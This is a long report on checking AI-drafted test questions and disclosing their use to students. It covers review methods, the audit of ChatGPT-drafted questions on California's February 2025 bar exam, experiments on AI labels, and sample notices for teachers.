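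In Wei and colleagues' study, Microsoft's small Phi-2 model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those it answered with more than 90 percent confidence. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the same 64 questions. Most teachers disagreed with Phi-2's answer on six of them. Gemini gave the same wrong answer as Phi-2 on four of those six, so using it to check the answer key would have caught only two.

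*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) proposes sending a question to a person when the model that wrote it and the model that checked it disagree, or when confidence is only moderate. That would save a lot of reading, but neither rule would have sent a teacher the four questions on which Phi-2 and Gemini were both wrong. Test makers who use this system should also have people review a random sample of the questions on which the models agree.

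A check works better when it differs in kind from the writer. Running a program, for example, shows what it prints, even if a model predicts something else. Models may also be better at checking answer keys written by people than their own, because people make different mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* found two wrong keys in a high-school exam this way, though a person still had to separate them from questions that were simply hard.

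Suppose again that 3 percent of a model's answer keys are wrong and that a quiz has 40 questions. If a reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong keys, 1.2 percent of all keys are still wrong, and the chance that the quiz contains at least one is 1 − 0.988⁴⁰, or about 38 percent. The 60 percent is an assumption, but Duan's checker caught about two-thirds of the wrong keys. In *LiveClin* (2026), which builds medical questions for testing AI, adding a model as critic raised accuracy from 84.5 to 93 percent, which removed just over half of the errors.

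| Review | Wrong keys that remain | Chance of at least one in 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 70% |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 1.2% | 38% |
| A second reviewer who catches 60% of the rest | 0.48% | 18% |
| A second reviewer with similar blind spots, who catches 20% of the rest | 0.96% | 32% |
| One reviewer who catches 96% | 0.12% | 5% |

A second reviewer who makes different mistakes from the first more than halves the risk of missing a fault, while one who makes similar mistakes takes just as much time but barely reduces it.

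### What makes review more than a formality

*Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, a study by Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell at the American Institutes for Research, tested 135 statements that ChatGPT-4 wrote for three personality tests of the kind an employer might use to choose staff. Four researchers reviewed the statements and found that about 20 percent did not relate to the intended trait and that many were near-duplicates. When 686 people then responded to these and to human-written statements, statistical tests flagged a much larger share of ChatGPT's statements than of the human-written ones for differences between demographic groups. Some of those differences were between native and non-native English speakers, but only about 46 participants were non-native speakers. Personality statements have no right answers, so the study could not check for wrong answer keys,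 but it shows that a trial can find important problems even after careful prompting.

In *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow draw practical lessons from this work. They advise test makers to define exactly what they want to measure before writing a prompt, and to include the purpose, audience, difficulty, format and good examples in the prompt. People should then check every question for accuracy, clarity and fit, because even AIR's long prompt produced redundant statements, and then try the questions on real test takers. They also recommend keeping the questions on a secure platform and telling test takers about the use of AI.

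Most teachers cannot run a trial on 700 people, but they can review questions more effectively at no extra cost. The teachers in Wei's study answered each question as a student would, and could choose "none of the above" if no option was right. A teacher can do the same by asking the chatbot to put the answer key on a separate page, then checking it only after answering. The key then cannot influence the teacher's answers, and any question where the two differ needs a closer look.

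The choice of second reader also matters. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* recommends involving teaching assistants or junior staff, with several levels of review for high-stakes tests. Someone who learned the subject recently may notice an implausible distractor or a confusing sentence that an expert overlooks. For a classroom quiz, a colleague who spends ten minutes answering the questions may find more faults than the quiz's author would in another half-hour of checking.

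Reviewers also need the time and authority to reject questions, and a reason to take care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are. A school or company can record who approved each question and how many each reviewer rejected. If someone approves hundreds in a row, the drafts may be exceptionally good, or the reviewer may have stopped reading closely.

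Testing companies can find out which reviewers catch errors by adding a few questions with known wrong answer keys to each batch and removing them afterwards. A reviewer who misses four out of ten of these has probably missed a similar share of the real errors, and the company can then add another check before students take the test.

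## What went wrong with the AI-written questions on California's bar exam?

In February 2025, about 4,200 people took California's bar exam, the test that decides who may practise law in the state. Twenty-nine of its 200 multiple-choice questions began as ChatGPT drafts. After the exam, analysts flagged 13 of these, or 45 percent, for statistical problems, about three times the rate among the other questions. Nobody had told the test takers, or the court that approved the new exam, that ChatGPT had drafted some of the questions.

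The fullest account is the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). The state legislature ordered the audit because the exam software crashed repeatedly, and it told the auditor to examine the AI-written questions as well.

### The missing topics

The State Bar of California, the public body that licenses the state's lawyers, used to get its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit. The State Bar wanted to let people take the exam from home, mainly to save money, but the NCBE does not allow remote exams with its questions. So the State Bar needed 200 questions of its own.

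The State Bar chose Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write the questions. Two days before the State Bar's board was due to discuss the contract in May 2024, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) wrote to Kaplan about copyright, and the signing slipped to 9 August. That left six months to write and check the questions for the February 2025 exam, work that can take the NCBE up to three years. Kaplan would have preferred to start with the July 2025 exam. The State Bar could have ordered NCBE questions and gone back to an in-person exam until 1 November, but it did not try out any of its new questions until 8 November.

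The contract asked for about the same number of questions in each of seven subjects, but it did not list the topics within them. It also let Kaplan reuse questions from the State Bar's first-year exam, which some law students take and which covers contracts, criminal law and torts. Kaplan therefore wrote very few questions in those subjects. In October, when staff worked out how many questions each topic needed, they found that the first-year exam had supplied too few questions on some topics and none on others.

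Staff assumed that Kaplan had no time to write more questions, so on 30 October one of them emailed ACS Ventures, the company that analysed the State Bar's exam statistics, and asked it to supply them. ACS had earlier advised the State Bar to try out 49 questions in November, although Kaplan's contract covered only 35, and had then written the other 14 itself with ChatGPT. Eleven of those did well enough to go on the real exam, so the other 18 machine-written questions came from the October request.

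The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition from April 2025, describes how ACS produced the questions. State Bar staff sent it the topics and the number of questions for each. ACS wrote prompts, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the drafts to give them all the same structure. It left the State Bar's reviewers to check whether each question was legally accurate, unbiased and suitable for a new lawyer.

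### A rule on AI for one supplier only

Kaplan's contract required people to conceive and write the questions, and allowed AI only for improving something a person had already written. Kaplan also had to disclose any use of AI before delivering its work. The contract ACS signed in December 2023 was for statistical services and did not mention AI or question writing, so staff relied on a clause that let the State Bar ask for additional research and advice.

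As a result, ACS did for this exam what Kaplan's contract barred Kaplan from doing. The contract's terms may have had more to do with ownership than with quality, since they also required Kaplan to follow the US Copyright Office's guidance. They applied only to Kaplan, so they had no effect once staff turned to another supplier.

The director of admissions and a State Bar lawyer had discussed AI drafting with ACS as early as May 2024, and the director received a copy of the October email. According to the auditor, no one on the staff told the executive director, the board or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which sets the exam's content. Nobody who still works at the State Bar can say who made the decision.

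The California Supreme Court, which must approve major changes to the exam, also did not know about the AI-written questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025). It had approved the new format in October 2024 based on a petition that described questions from Kaplan. The State Bar disclosed the use of AI in a news release on 21 April 2025, almost two months after the exam, and the justices demanded details. In a statement to the Daily Journal, the State Bar blamed admissions staff for not clearly informing its leaders and called the failure "a breakdown".

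The staff might well have got permission if they had asked. In the month it approved the new format, the court recommended that the State Bar look into new technologies, including AI, that could make testing cheaper and more reliable. A request would also have given someone a reason to ask who would check that ChatGPT's questions were legally correct.

### Three checks before the exam

The State Bar had three ways to catch a bad question before test takers saw it: panels of lawyers, a legal expert and a trial.

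The panels consisted of 17 volunteers, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers. They judged whether each question was accurate, unbiased and suitable for a new lawyer, without knowing who or what had written it. Hiding the source guards against prejudice for or against machines, but it also kept the panels from knowing which questions needed the most attention. Kaplan's lawyers had already reviewed their company's questions several times, whereas no lawyer had read the 29 from ChatGPT.

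The State Bar had set no qualifications for panel members. Staff started with people they knew from earlier projects and law schools, and one member's law licence was inactive.

After the panels, one expert edited the questions in all seven subjects, whereas the NCBE uses 14 experts, two for each subject. The State Bar left 23 questions out of his review because they had done well in the November trial and staff wanted to use them as benchmarks, which works only if the wording stays the same. That is a good reason not to edit them, but he could still have read them and rejected any that were wrong. The State Bar later excluded four of the 23 from scoring, two of them because the expert thought they might be legally inaccurate. ABA Journal's *Audit of California bar exam disaster blames poor planning, contract failures* reports that the 23 had no review at all, but the panels had read them.

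The expert did not read all 200 questions until twelve days before the exam. He found 60 that needed small corrections and six more that might misstate the law. By then the State Bar had printed the exam and loaded it into the testing software, so it corrected none of them. It could only leave the six out of the scoring after the exam.

The trial in November covered 49 questions, and the best 35 went on the exam. Nobody had tried out the other 165.

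After the exam, the State Bar excluded 29 questions from scoring. The exam also had 29 machine-written questions, but only six of them were among those excluded. The panels had raised concerns about 17 of the excluded questions and passed the other 12. The expert saw 25 of the excluded questions in his first review and approved them all after making his own changes.

The auditor takes these figures as a sign that the review worked badly. The expert's record supports that, but the panels' 59 percent is harder to judge because the auditor does not say how many of the scored questions the panels also criticised. If they objected to half of all questions, 59 percent would be hardly better than picking at random. The most common fault on the exam was low or negative discrimination, which reviewers can rarely detect by reading a question, so a proper trial would have found more of the bad questions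 than a better panel would have.

### How ChatGPT's questions performed

ACS flagged 40 of the 200 questions for being too easy or too hard, having wrong options that almost nobody chose, or having low or negative discrimination. The table combines the auditor's figures with those in the State Bar's petition.

| | ChatGPT (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
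| Flagged for performance problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possible legal errors | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Counted towards scores | 23 | 100 | 48 |

The State Bar removed 21 percent of ChatGPT's questions from scoring, against 15 and 11 percent for the other two groups, but these figures understate the gap. It removed all 17 questions with negative discrimination, and 12 others for possible legal errors or to reach a planned number of questions in each subject. All six of ChatGPT's removed questions had negative discrimination. If the 17 had been distributed at random across the exam, the chance of six or more being among ChatGPT's 29 questions would have been only about 2 percent.

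In its petition, the State Bar compared only the scored questions, which left out the worst ones. Among the scored questions, average discrimination was similar, at 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.21 for Kaplan and 0.19 for the first-year exam. Across all the questions on the exam, the averages were 0.13 for ChatGPT and about 0.18 for each of the other two.

On one of ChatGPT's criminal law questions, half of the test takers chose option B and only 34 percent chose A, the official answer. Those who chose A also tended to do worse on the rest of the exam. This pattern often means that the answer key is wrong, but the expert found possible legal errors in six questions, none of them ChatGPT's. Either the key was right and the question misled good candidates, or he missed a mistake. The State Bar has not published the question with these figures, so outsiders cannot tell which.

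### One company in four roles

ACS wrote 29 of the questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, analysed the results, chose which questions to leave out and recommended a pass mark. It also trained the panel members and summarised their comments, including those on its own questions. Katie Moran, a law professor who specialises in bar exam preparation, objected in Fortune's *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (2025) to the State Bar paying ACS to assess and approve questions that ACS had written.

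The figures show no sign that ACS protected its own work. ACS's own analysis found that its questions were the weakest, and it removed all of those with negative discrimination. It kept 7 of its own 13 flagged questions and 12 of the other 27, a difference too small to mean much. The auditor warns of perceived conflicts of interest but does not accuse ACS of favouring itself.

The arrangement also did less obvious harm. As a statistics company, ACS was well placed to find statistical faults in its questions, but it could not supply the legal knowledge they lacked. A separate reviewer who knew how ACS had made the questions would have had good reason to ask for a lawyer to check them first. The people at ACS who knew had also promised to deliver the questions, with about ten weeks to go before the State Bar finalised the exam.

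### Was AI the cause?

ChatGPT's scored questions were easier than the others, as machine-written questions usually are. Test takers answered an average of 70 percent of them correctly, compared with 66 percent of Kaplan's and 63 percent of those from the first-year exam. Subject matter does not explain why ACS flagged so many of ChatGPT's questions. In criminal law and procedure, ACS flagged 8 of ChatGPT's 14 questions and 1 of the 15 others.

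But the machine-written questions differed from the rest in several ways. ACS wrote them on topics that the first-year exam had missed, so even comparisons within one subject are between different topics. ACS had weeks to write its questions, while Kaplan had months, and no lawyer worked on the ACS questions before the panels did. There were only 29 machine-written questions. ACS also used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

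The trial may help explain which questions were flagged. ACS had written two questions for it in each of the seven subjects. The exam included six ChatGPT questions in civil procedure, evidence and real property, where the first-year exam had left no gap to fill, so these almost certainly came from the trial. ACS flagged none of the six, although one narrowly missed its target for discrimination. All 13 flagged questions were in contracts, criminal law and torts. In those subjects, at most five of ChatGPT's 23 questions can have been in the trial, so at least eight of the 13 were probably new to everyone who took the exam.

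Six questions are too few to prove that the trial made the difference. Kaplan's questions in the same three subjects were flagged at a rate of 14 percent, and at that rate six questions would all avoid a flag about 40 percent of the time. Still, a lack of testing explains the pattern at least as well as machine authorship does. A fairer experiment would have had lawyers and ChatGPT write questions on the same topics, to the same deadline, and put both sets through the same review.

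The data also have weaknesses. The auditor rates the State Bar's records on the questions as "of undetermined reliability" but considers the evidence sufficient for its findings as a whole. More than half of the test takers who answered a survey reported crashes or freezes, which must have made the statistics less reliable for every kind of question.

The auditor wrote that using AI "was not inherently problematic" and that the fault lay in adopting it without a plan, without safeguards and without telling the people in charge. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it should not reassure anyone who plans to use machine-written questions under similar pressure, because a chatbot is most tempting when the deadline is tight, the topic has been neglected and there is no time for a trial.

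### How much did the questions change the results?

The State Bar and the court adjusted the scores because of the crashes and other failures in running the exam, not because of ChatGPT's questions. After the adjustment, the pass rate rose from an estimated 36 percent to 65.3 percent.

| Adjustment | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| A lower pass mark, and estimated scores for missing answers | +22 points |
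| The higher of two graders' scores on written answers | +5.4 points |
| Essay scores in place of lower scores on the practical legal task | +1.9 points |

ChatGPT wrote 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice section was worth half of the exam, so its questions carried roughly 7 percent of the total score. The section was still reliable, scoring 0.89 when testers want at least 0.80. Removing the 29 worst or doubtful questions had raised that figure only slightly, from 0.87. One or two dozen weak questions do limited damage in a test this long.

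A test taker near the pass mark could still have been hurt by one of the seven flagged questions that ACS wrote and the State Bar kept. The adjustments probably made up for most of that. ACS recommended a multiple-choice pass mark of 120 out of 171, and the Committee of Bar Examiners lowered it to 114 because of the technical problems. If the software had worked, the State Bar would have had no reason to lower the mark, and the flawed questions would have mattered more.

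### What the State Bar changed

The State Bar accepted all of the auditor's recommendations, and had begun making changes before the audit appeared.

| Weakness in 2025 | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff chose AI drafting without telling leaders | Since November 2025, the board must approve any use of AI to draft bar exam questions |
| Staff picked panel members through their contacts | The court approved rules in December 2025 that require a law licence in good standing and proof of expertise |
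| One expert covered seven subjects | The Committee of Bar Examiners approved a plan for 21 experts, three for each subject |
| Corrections came after printing | The auditor asked for a standard review, with time for corrections, by December 2026 |
| One company wrote, reviewed and analysed questions | The State Bar will separate these roles if it writes its own exam again |
| Staff had no duty to report major changes | The auditor asked for a policy by January 2027 that makes them do so |

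Board approval would have prevented the secrecy but would not by itself have improved the questions. Even if a board had approved ChatGPT drafts in October 2024, there might have been no time to try them out. The standard review matters more for quality, and the auditor recommends applying it to every question, whatever its source. That would avoid the mistake in the 2024 contracts, whose rules depended on who supplied the question.

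California has stopped using its own questions. The court ordered a return to the NCBE's multiple-choice exam, and Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Nears Its Next Exam Decision* (2026) reports a pass rate of 30.8 percent for February 2026, close to the usual level for that month. On 15 July 2026, six days after the audit, the court decided to adopt the NCBE's new national exam from July 2028 (Balassone, *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*, 2026).

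The legal disputes have concerned the software. The State Bar settled its claims against Meazure Learning, the company that ran the exam, and test takers reached their own settlement with the company a month later, according to Law360's *Deal Reached In California Bar Exam Class Action*. The test takers' settlement is worth $1.35 million and requires the company to carry out quality checks before future bar exams.

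The new rules on question writing may soon apply to another test. The court has asked the Committee of Bar Examiners to propose, by 26 February 2027, an additional test on California law for use from July 2029. The State Bar has not yet decided whether the test will include multiple-choice questions.

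## Should students be told that a machine wrote the questions?

The people who took California's bar exam in February 2025 learned about ChatGPT's part in it from a news release almost two months later. Most students who take a machine-written quiz probably never find out. In most cases their teachers should tell them, whether or not the law requires it. One short notice for the whole test is enough, but it should say who checked the questions and how to challenge one, because knowing only that a machine was involved is of little use to a student.

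### What students lose when nobody tells them

A teacher who hands out a machine-written quiz without saying so has not lied, but students will make assumptions about who wrote it. *Should Educators Put Disclosures on Teaching Materials When They Use AI?* (Young, 2024) reports that Jane Rosenzweig, who directs Harvard's writing centre, assumes a student wrote a paper unless the student says otherwise, and imagines that her students expect the same of her feedback. Students probably also assume that their teacher wrote the test questions, or at least read each one. Being wrong about who wrote the first draft is harmless if the teacher did read each question, but otherwise students are relying on a check that never took place.

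Not telling students that a machine wrote the questions also makes it harder for them to challenge one. A student whose answer disagrees with the answer key has to decide which to doubt, and the sensible choice depends on how often the key is wrong. The table shows the chance that a student marked wrong was right, for a student who knows 95 percent of the answers and one who knows 60 percent.

| Share of answer keys that are wrong | Strong student | Weaker student |
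|---|---|---|
| 3% (an unchecked chatbot, say) | 37% | 4% |
| 1% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | under 1% |

The strong student should query an unchecked key nearly every time and can mostly accept a well-checked one. The weaker student has little reason to complain in either case. The odds that the key is wrong change with the error rate that remains after checking, so a label that mentions only AI doesn't tell students which row they are in. It may also encourage weaker students to blame the machine for their own mistakes, leaving the teacher to answer many unfounded complaints.

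### What disclosure does to trust

Experiments mostly suggest that disclosing AI use lowers trust, although people often defend disclosure as a way to build it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants had less trust in people who said they had relied on AI, and liking technology only slightly reduced the effect. In one comparison, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16 percent when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. The loss may be smaller for a quiz, because writing questions is less personal than grading, but these experiments do not settle that.

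Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. That is a reason for teachers to disclose it early, but how strong a reason depends on how likely students are to find out. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above one half. Students seldom find out just by reading the questions. In *LLMs in the Classroom*, 23 students estimated how likely it was that a person alone had written each question on their quizzes and exams. Their estimates averaged 62 percent for the instructor's questions and 60 percent for ChatGPT's. Students usually find out some other way, such as through a glaring error or a colleague's remark.

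Teachers do not earn students' trust by hiding something students would want to know, even if keeping quiet might preserve that trust. These experiments are more useful as evidence that individual teachers lose trust by being honest. A school can reduce that loss by asking every teacher to give the same notice, so that no teacher looks worse than their colleagues. Schilke and Reimann suggest that a compulsory rule works if people fear exposure, and they mention AI detectors as a way to catch those who don't comply. Records of how each test was made would be more reliable, because machine-written questions are hard to recognise.

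Passing off a machine's work as a person's carries a further risk. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 adults a programming tutorial with feedback at four points, all written by Claude Sonnet 4. Two groups learned that the feedback came from an AI system. One of them received it almost at once and the other after a minute. The third group also waited a minute but read that a human teaching assistant had reviewed their code.

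Participants who believed their feedback came from a teaching assistant spent about 28 percent longer on the tutorial than those who waited the same time for feedback labelled as AI. But 23 of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group did not believe a teaching assistant was involved, and they wrote shorter and simpler programs than the people who knew their feedback came from AI. They also skimmed the feedback more often.

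Morris and Maes assigned the labels at random, but they could not control who believed them. Doubters may have been less engaged to begin with, although they resembled the believers in coding experience and attitudes to AI. The finding that believers worked longer has the same weakness, because it leaves out nearly half of the group, and it did not pass the stricter statistical threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The study also tested feedback rather than quiz questions, which students have less reason to suspect a machine wrote. Still, the false label gave no clear benefit to the group as a whole, and it may have harmed those who doubted it. A teacher who labels a chatbot's questions "written by your instructor" risks the same harm for little benefit.

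Opinion surveys are weaker evidence, and they conflict. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026), in *From Novelty to Normalisation*, collected 1,314 student responses at Ulster University in Northern Ireland over three years. Students consistently wanted to know when an instructor used AI-created resources. Their confidence in such resources fell by 0.18 points on a five-point scale between 2024 and 2026. It is easy to say one would like to be informed, so the answers show a preference but not how much students would use the information.

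Steve Baule, who teaches at Winona State University in Minnesota, got a different answer. He reports in Inside Higher Ed that only 25 percent of his graduate class in educational technology thought instructors should disclose their use of generative AI in teaching materials. One student wrote that soon "nearly all of us" would use AI to develop course materials. Some of the students were evidently answering as teachers, who would have to write the disclosures, as well as students, who would read them.

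### Does an AI label bias students against a question?

Labelling questions as machine-written could do harm if it led students to think badly of sound questions. The closest test of this is an experiment at the University of Bonn, which Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues report in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*. In June 2025 they invited 380 second-year medical students to a voluntary practice exam in neurophysiology, and 145 took part. A specialist at the medical school wrote 20 of the 40 questions. GPT-4o wrote the other 20 on the same topics, and a neurophysiologist checked them for accuracy and did not need to change any.

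The team divided the questions into two blocks, each with ten from the specialist and ten from GPT-4o. Students read that a medical educator had written one block and ChatGPT the other. The label was false for half the questions in each block, which let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the true author. After each question, students rated its relevance to their upcoming exam and the quality of its wording from 1 to 7.

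Students rated a question's wording lower when it was labeled as ChatGPT's, whoever had written it. The label lowered the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 43 percent (odds ratio 0.57). For example, a student with a 60 percent chance of giving a question a 6 or 7 under the human label would have had about a 46 percent chance under the ChatGPT label. Average ratings for wording differed little, ranging from 5.4 to 5.8 out of 7. The ChatGPT label also slightly lowered ratings of relevance. Students who liked AI, or thought they understood it well, were no less affected by the label.

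The order of the blocks is a serious weakness. The block with the human label came first, and the block with the ChatGPT label came second. The researchers shuffled the questions within each block but do not report swapping the blocks for some students. Everyone answered 40 questions and gave 80 ratings in one sitting, so a student who grew tired or impatient would have rated the second block lower even if it had carried no label.

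The study also seems to have used only one version of the questionnaire, so each question would have carried the same label for every student. If a few clumsy questions landed in the second block by chance, the difference they made would look like an effect of the label. The analysis allowed for some students being stricter than others, but not for some questions being worse worded. A firmer test would need four versions of the questionnaire, with the blocks in both orders and each block under both labels.

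The true effect could also be larger than the one measured in Bonn. The researchers note that experiments that show each person both labels tend to find a weaker bias, perhaps because people notice how similar the two kinds of work are. Students might also judge machine-written questions more harshly on an exam that counted.

The most important question for fairness is whether the label changes students' marks. The team did not test this because it did not expect a label to affect how students answered. It compared scores only by who had actually written the questions. Students got 77 percent of ChatGPT's questions right and 48 percent of the specialist's, while average discrimination was practically equal, at 0.29 and 0.30. This difference in difficulty matters far more to students than a few tenths of a point on a rating scale. A student who scored 77 percent on ChatGPT's practice questions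 could feel ready for the specialist's exam and then get half of it wrong. Teachers who hand out machine-written practice questions should warn students that the exam may be harder.

Labels can also affect readers outside education. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a random sample of British adults saw the same article, half of them with an AI label. The label made people think the text less accurate, though its broader effects were limited. Some earlier experiments had found no significant effect on credibility or quality.

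Lower confidence is not always bias. A reader who cannot check a text reasonably uses its source as a clue, and a chatbot's unchecked answer key deserves some doubt. But it is unfair to doubt a carefully checked question as much as one that nobody has read. The obvious remedy is to tell students about the check, but no experiment has shown that this works for test questions. The Bonn paper cites a German study in which people rated the same medical advice as less reliable when the label named AI, whether alone or together with a human, so naming a reviewer may not fully restore confidence.

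Teachers can limit any remaining bias by using one notice for the whole test instead of marking individual questions, so that students can't single out the machine-written ones to skip or second-guess.

### Textbook question banks were never disclosed

Teachers borrowed questions long before chatbots existed, and hardly anyone thought students needed to know. Marc Watkins, a writing lecturer at the University of Mississippi, tells Young that professors take materials from the web without always citing them and that schoolteachers rarely say where theirs come from. Young also reports a survey by the newspaper Education Week in which about 80 percent of teachers saw no need to tell students and parents when they planned lessons with AI, and most of the educators said the same about designing assessments. Some compared AI to a calculator or to content from a textbook.

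The comparison with publishers' question banks is fair, but using those banks caused problems too. *Cheating and the generational divide* (Berrett, 2010) describes a business course at the University of Central Florida whose instructor, Richard Quinn, told students in the first lecture that he was responsible for creating the test. The midterm actually came from the textbook publisher's question bank. At least 200 of the 600 students had obtained the questions beforehand, and scores ran a grade and a half higher than usual. Quinn made the whole class take a new exam.

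Some students said they thought the publisher's questions were a study guide, because Quinn had told them he wrote his own exams. The university rejected this excuse, which is clearly weak because no student spoke up when the familiar questions appeared. A university spokesman also defended the use of publishers' exams as "not uncommon", according to The Oracle, a student newspaper. But if Quinn had accurately told students in the first lecture where his questions came from, they would not have had this excuse, and honest students would have known to avoid the publisher's question bank. His class is therefore a poor argument for keeping the source of exam questions from students.

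The case also shows a danger in saying too much. If a lecturer announces the chatbot, the notes and the exact prompt, students can more easily generate similar questions before the exam. It is enough to tell students beforehand that a chatbot drafted some questions, and to keep the prompt private until the test is over.

A disclosure rule that covered only machine-written questions would still be hard to justify. Teachers have a more urgent duty to tell students whether a chatbot's questions were checked, because it's possible that nobody has read them, whereas a publisher's questions have usually been written by a person and perhaps edited. But a teacher who copies questions from an old bank without reading them leaves students just as exposed to errors, and owes them the same information.

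### When every test carries the label

If nearly all tests involve AI, a label saying so will be as uninformative as a note that the teacher used a computer. At ETS, most test content already starts with AI. Alana Winnick, who directs educational technology for a school district in New York State, used to end some emails with a line saying she had written them with AI. She tells Young that she meant the line to raise awareness and doubts anyone will need it in ten years.

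Winnick is probably right about labels that mention only the machine, but teachers will still check some tests more carefully than others. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) describes how much this checking can vary, drawing on interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. One computer science teacher asked AI for a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. The label "made with AI" would apply equally to those twelve uncorrected questions and to a paper that the teacher had corrected line by line.

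Farooq and colleagues conclude that people take disclosure as a statement about whether the teacher reviewed the work, and that a label that says only that AI was used hides the review. The one student in their study accepted AI-written feedback if it carried the teacher's own judgement, but rejected feedback that the teacher had pasted without reading. One teacher expected students to conclude that anyone who disclosed AI use did not work hard. A single student cannot represent students in general, and Farooq and colleagues call for experiments on whether reporting the review changes trust. Even if it does not, students who know what the teacher checked can judge how far to rely on the answer key.

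### What to put in a notice

Four pieces of information are worth separating, because they cost the teacher different amounts of effort and help students in different ways.

| Information | Example | What a student can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "ChatGPT drafted some of these questions." | Compare a strange question with the course notes |
| Extent | "It drafted 15 of the 40." | See how much of the mark depends on machine drafts |
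| Checking | "Two lecturers answered every question without the key." | Decide how far to trust the key |
| Appeal | "Email Dr Lind by 21 March." | Get an error corrected |

A teacher with room for only one sentence should tell students how to appeal a faulty question. This helps with every faulty question, including those that people wrote, and students can use it without knowing anything about AI. Telling students that a machine wrote the questions is the easiest disclosure to make, but the least useful by itself.

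Existing disclosure templates tend to cover whether AI was used and whether the instructor checked its output. Kent State University's *GAI Use Disclosure* page offers a syllabus sentence for disclosing that AI helped develop some course materials and that the instructor reviewed and edited them for accuracy. Students cannot tell from this whether "some course materials" includes the midterm. The page also has a statement for instructors who do not use AI, which lists test questions among the things they write themselves. Once some instructors publish that statement, students may start to draw conclusions about those who don't.

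TeachAI, a group of education organisations, goes further. It says in its toolkit for schools that a teacher or student who uses an AI system must disclose and explain its use. Pat Yongpradit, who leads the group, tells Young that his personal view is "it depends". He thinks teachers should disclose grading with AI, but might not need to disclose help with an email or part of a lesson plan. Writing a test is closer to grading than to writing an email, since students' marks depend on the test.

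### A framework with four levels

*From Prompt to Practice* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026), by Carol Damm and Lance Eaton, sorts the use of AI in course materials into four levels to help universities decide how much to say about it.

| Level | What the AI does | What staff keep on file | What students learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Suggests ideas or small edits | A short internal note and the saved chat | Nothing required |
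| Moderate | Drafts parts, such as a bank of quiz questions, which a person revises | The original draft and the revised version | A note in the syllabus or beside the material |
| Significant | Drafts the core of a major part, such as a full set of assessments | An edit log, the reason for using AI and the accuracy checks | A public statement in the course materials |
| Comprehensive | Produces most of the course content | Everything from the prompts to the final text, in permanent storage | A detailed account of AI's role, its limits and the checks |

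Damm and Eaton distinguish documentation, the full record that colleagues can inspect, from disclosure, the short statement that students read. Students need the statement to know there is anything to ask about, and nobody can verify it without the record. Damm and Eaton also warn that too much disclosure can overwhelm people. Their 14-word sample sentence for a syllabus says that a generative AI tool drafted some quiz questions and that the instructor reviewed them.

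The framework works well for course materials but less well for tests, because its levels depend on how much the machine wrote, not on what the student stands to lose. A practice quiz written entirely by a chatbot would count as significant. California's bar exam, where ChatGPT drafted only a small share of the questions, would probably count as moderate and need only a short note. The sample statements also include no instructions for challenging a mistake. Test makers can still use the levels to describe how much the machine helped, but how much they disclose about checking and appeals should depend on the stakes.

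In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were content with an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to confirm any grade that counted. The study was about grading, not writing questions, and staff on the course already checked automatic grades during exams, which may have shaped what students expected.

### Two sample notices

The first notice is for an ungraded practice quiz.

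> ChatGPT drafted these 20 questions from the week 5 slides. Dr Osei read them once and corrected three. No class has tried them yet, and the exam may be harder. This quiz does not count towards your grade. If an answer looks wrong to you, compare it with chapter 5 and post the question number on the course forum. Dr Osei will reply there by Friday.

A student who reads this notice knows that the questions have been checked only by one quick reading, and can doubt the answer key without feeling foolish. A student who scores 18 out of 20 has a reason to keep studying. Students can share what they find on the forum, which helps the whole class. The notice takes about two minutes to write, so using the chatbot still saves time.

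The second notice is for a graded exam. Students should get it with the exam instructions, some days beforehand.

> A chatbot drafted 15 of the 40 questions on this exam, and Dr Osei wrote the rest. Dr Osei and Dr Lind each answered all 40 without seeing the answer key, then rewrote or dropped every question where either of them disagreed with the key. You can see your paper and the key from 14 March. If you think the key is wrong on any of the 40 questions, or that a question has two right answers, you can email Dr Lind with your reasons by 21 March. If we change the key, we will re-mark everyone's paper.

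The notice does not identify the 15 questions, so students have no reason to treat them differently during the exam. It gives students more reason to trust the key than the practice notice does, and it provides a date, a person and a procedure for complaints if they still disagree. Students who would never write to a lecturer also benefit, because any correction to the key applies to every paper. Dr Lind handles the complaints because it is easier to judge a question fairly if somebody else wrote it.

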